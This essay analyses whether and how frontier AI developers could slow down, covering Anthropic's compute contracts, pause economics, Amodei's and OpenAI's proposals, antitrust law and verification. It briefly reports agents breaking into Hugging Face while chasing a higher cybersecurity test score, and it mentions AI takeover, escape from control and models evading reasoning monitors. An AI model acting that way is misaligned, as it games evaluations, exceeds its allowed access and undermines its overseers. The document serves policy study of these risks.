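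Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board can accept lower profits to pursue its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly, but it does not have to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Employees own shares, so many of the people who could support a slowdown would lose money from it.

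The board can legally disappoint shareholders to serve the company's public mission, but the company must still pay what it owes to lenders and to suppliers such as Google.

### Do the contracts force a company to train?

The contract terms that Zinner and Cape Fear Advisors describe don't require Anthropic to develop a new model. The company could use the chips to serve customers, some of whom want more capacity than they get. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

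However, customers would probably not use all of the capacity. At a gross margin of 85%, the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 would buy enough computing for about $471 billion of sales, nearly six times October's annual rate. Lower prices would increase use, but probably not sixfold within a year.

Take-or-pay contracts encourage a company to train whenever it has more chips than its customers need, because it must pay for the chips whether or not it uses them. Suppose a training run needs chips that cost $500 million under such a contract. If no customer wants those chips, cancelling the run saves almost nothing, so the run is worthwhile even if it brings only a modest improvement. If customers would pay $2 billion to use them, the run costs the company $2 billion in lost sales.

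Anthropic's cash gives it time to choose. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. If revenue stayed at $80 billion a year, other costs still took a third of revenue, and Anthropic paid suppliers on the reported schedule, it would be about $17 billion short in the first year and $64 billion short in each later year. Its cash would then last until the middle of 2029, or until about September 2028 if revenue averaged only $40 billion a year. The share sale would add about a year in either case.

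The contracts put pressure on Anthropic to develop new models mainly because its rivals are developing them too. Anthropic needs to double its revenue, and it can hardly do that with its current models if customers keep leaving for better ones.

Anthropic also chose these commitments, partly because it planned to train larger models. It can still reduce the commitments by giving notice on its two SpaceXAI agreements, one from January 2027 and the other from March. Ending both would stop payments of $3.1 billion a month by about the end of May. That alone would not prove that Anthropic was slowing down, because it has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

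## What would it cost to slow down, alone or together?

A developer that stopped research would save so much money that its profits would usually rise at first. If it stopped alone, it would then lose customers to rivals with better models. If all the leading developers stopped, those customers would have few better models to switch to, but developers outside the agreement would keep catching up.

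### An invented company

Suppose a company has revenue of 100 a month and a gross margin of 50%, spends 60 a month on research and has no other costs. If it continues the research and its revenue stays level, it loses 10 a month, or 120 over a year. Now suppose its revenue would halve every six months if it stopped research while its rivals continued. Its gross profit would fall from 50 a month to 12.5 by the end of the year, and would total about 325 for the year. If its rivals stopped too and its revenue stayed level, it would earn 600 over the year.

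Stopping alone improves the year's result by 445 but weakens the company's future position. After a year, its revenue is down to 25 a month, and its gross profit would pay for only a fifth of the research it used to do. It would need investors' money to start again, with a model a year behind its rivals'. If it had continued, it would have lost 120 but would still have revenue of 100 a month and an up-to-date model.

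Other assumptions change the result for the year:

| Assumption | Continue | Stop alone | Stop together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −120 | 325 | 600 |
| The company must still pay 40 of the 60 | −120 | −155 | 120 |
| Followers catch up after three months and competition removes the margin | −120 | 127 | 150 |
| Revenue grows 10% a month with new models, or 5% if everyone stops | 349 | 325 | 796 |

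The second row describes a company with long-term computing contracts. Unless it can sell the spare capacity, stopping alone costs it more than continuing, even in the first year. In the third row, a joint pause protects the leaders' profits only until followers match their models.

In the last row, the companies still earn the most over the year by pausing together. But from the thirteenth month, they would make more each month if they had all continued, because better models would have brought in more business. This assumes research still costs 60 a month. If research costs grew as fast as revenue, continuing would lose money every month.

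A pause would also cost customers money by slowing the fall in prices. If the cost of a task kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year. If better chips were the only thing lowering the cost, it would be about 71 cents. A pause that still let companies build smaller, more efficient models would cost customers much less.

### Amodei's speed limit

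Sam Altman said an incident in July 2026 forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reports. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

The incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

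Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now argued that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

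In November he followed this with five principles for a US law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These companies would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally;
- let the government or licensed testers examine models and block their release or further training;
- give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have;
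- wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- hold back models whose safety and security have not kept pace with their capabilities.

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has recently launched a flagship about every seven weeks. If every launch counted as a significant advance, its researchers would always be working with a model one or two releases old.

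Anthropic is taking some smaller steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

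The 14-day wait should cost little revenue, because it restricts only how Anthropic uses the model in its own research. The pretraining delay could cost more. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the invented company went six extra weeks without a new model, its monthly revenue would fall by about 15%.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have welcomed the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

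In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, the waits would delay that by only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic's research institute wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who is in front. Amodei goes less far in his November essay, calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

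### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal would limit the models themselves. Pachocki suggested that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable.

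He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models first produced groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76. At the rate of improvement METR measured in 2026, they would get from 0.76 to that range in five to six months, so a limit at that level would soon matter.

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but raised three objections to a limit based on loss:

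- It misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index of capabilities that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.
- Developers can change the number by changing how they train a model or format the test.
- A limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

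Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a word contributes 1.8 to the loss. A model that splits it into two tokens has an average loss of 0.9 per token, while one that splits it into three has 0.6, although both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared text would fix this.

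Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at the same pretraining loss, open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on how far developers could lower pretraining loss would at most about halve the speed of progress, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. The limit might slow progress less, because developers would move researchers and chips from pretraining to other methods.

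*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

They also warn about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. If researchers keep finding better training methods, a company that leaves the agreement could apply them all at once. They still support a limit because it would provide more time, and companies could improve the rules later.

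### Moving chips from research to customers

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, prefers to limit how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing away from research on capabilities and towards customers and safety. They illustrate the change with these shares, which do not quite add up to 100% because of rounding:

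| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The starting shares are not far from Anthropic's. In the first half of 2026, up to 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went to serving customers.

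Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used and how many chip-hours it took. Staff and AI systems would then classify the jobs and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. Anything that improved capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

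Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI improving AI) by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use the year to agree on something more lasting.

Under this plan, a company would pay for the same chips but have about 2.7 times as much computing to sell to customers. If it sold all of it, the company would make more money as long as its average price fell by less than 63%. Some of the extra capacity would sell at current prices, because many of Anthropic's customers report shortages.

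Selling all of it at once would be much harder. OpenRouter data suggest that a 10% price cut increases use of a single model by about 7%. If total demand responded the same way, the price would have to fall by nearly 80% and revenue would drop by about 40%. Total demand could respond even less, because part of that 7% comes from customers switching from other models, which they would have no new reason to do if every company cut prices.

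Growth could solve this problem. If use kept growing by 47% a quarter, as fast as Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026, customers would need all the extra capacity within eight months. Nobody knows whether use would grow that fast without better models.

The plan would create its own overhang, since a company could quickly move the chips back to research. Customers could also use the cheaper tokens for their own AI research.

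### Would an agreement be legal?

US competition law is a serious obstacle to an agreement because it could benefit the companies while harming their customers. When the invented company and its rivals stop together, each is better off by 720 over the year, but customers wait longer for better and cheaper models. Manufacturers that agreed to hold back new products could benefit in the same way.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But some agreements, including those that fix prices or limit output, are normally illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause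 as a limit on output.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies.

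The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low |
| Each company signs separately with an auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| Companies sign an agreement with one another | High |
| A law requires the pause | Low |

Companies need commitments, inspections and penalties to trust one another, but these would also help prove in court that they had made an illegal agreement. Even a company that expected to win in court might refuse to sign, because it could face years of lawsuits and owe triple damages if it lost.

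Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as limits that companies would adopt individually, which may be legally safer than a joint contract. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. His proposed law would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

Competition authorities could also help without new legislation. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that they issue guidance stating that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that legal uncertainty may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing, but it opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and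 Rao, 2026) also opposes a general exemption and calls the industry's request for one a ruse.

### Companies that do not join

A slowdown by the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. If the leaders halved their speed and Moonshot kept its current pace, Moonshot would catch up in about six months, or in about three if the leaders stopped completely.

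These followers also compete for the leaders' main business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drive Anthropic's growth. A joint slowdown could therefore reduce the leaders' profits, as in the third row of the first table.

Followers might also slow down once they had nothing left to copy, because they would need their own discoveries and chips to get ahead.

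Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A one-year lead would be gone in two years if American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies did not. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to prolong the lead, and talks with China about safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei never shows how a small lead in AI models would become military domination.

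Similar arguments apply to American companies that refuse to join. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that companies can afford costly safety measures only if they have a lead and some market power. He expects that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open the option of a similar plan, in which careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe before releasing it.

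Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to openly trying to dominate, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys accelerate a dangerous technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races to set an example also induces others to race.

A company could also pause for a limited time to see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which the company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody joins. If the invented company tried this for three months, it would lose about 23 of gross profit and save up to 180 of research spending, though it would save less if it kept paying for staff and chips. It would restart with 29% less revenue, compared with 75% less after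 a year-long pause.

### How would companies check on one another?

Any plan that slows development has to restrict computing, staff or methods, or make companies use them less efficiently. Larsen and Dean therefore argue that almost every plan needs reliable records of computing, because without them a company could follow the rules on some chips and break them on others.

Classifying the work is difficult even with complete records. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may improve both safety and usefulness. Companies can also train on conversations with customers, so Larsen and Dean would count the computing used to generate those conversations towards capabilities.

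Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and has published some figures on its own development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates computing and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies agree to slow down, so outsiders could use them as a baseline.

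Amodei compares the evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators working under a voluntary agreement with a company can report a broken promise but can't punish it. Public reports could still be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

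### Do the leaders want to protect their position?

A slowdown would suit a company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf does not think the industry can regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that AI researchers without ties to the large companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.

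This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but a sincere proposal can still protect the company that makes it. Amodei's proposed law covers only companies near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers. But a newcomer that got close to the frontier would face the same limits, which might keep it from overtaking the leaders.

Other parts of his proposal would burden Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. One way to judge whether a slowdown serves the public is to look at who sets the limits and how the companies use the money they save. In the invented example, a joint pause frees 60 a month, and a law could require the companies to spend it on safety research.

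### What pricing can do

Companies could make it easier to slow down by earning more from the models they already have.

One way to slow down is to replace models less often. Suppose the invented company spends 240 on each new model and replaces it every four months. Each model earns a gross profit of 200, which is 40 less than it cost. If every company waited eight months, each model would earn a gross profit of 400, which is 160 more than it cost. If only this company waited, and its revenue held steady for four months and then halved every six months, the model would earn a gross profit of about 360. But the company's revenue would have fallen by 37% by the time the next model arrived. Keeping old models on sale for longer is easier, but a company can do that while still releasing new ones.

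Long contracts for existing models would protect a company's income while it slowed down. Few customers would sign them while prices are falling fast, because a 30% discount is worth little if the same work may cost over 90% less in a year. Customers would probably also ask for access to newer models, as in a contract to spend a minimum amount on any of the company's models, and the company would then have to keep developing new ones. If all the leading companies slowed down, customers would risk less by committing to an existing model.

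Cutting the price of existing models would make a new one less profitable. In the earlier pricing example, selling the old model at cost left a newcomer with too little to gain from building a better one. But the existing seller would have to give up its $300 profit, and a newcomer with a much better model would still enter. The leading companies could not safely agree to cut prices together either, because courts condemn price-fixing as readily as agreements to limit output.

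Even if prices discouraged new releases, a company could keep a model to itself and use it to build a better one. Slowing this internal work requires a limit on research, such as Amodei's waiting period or a cap on computing.
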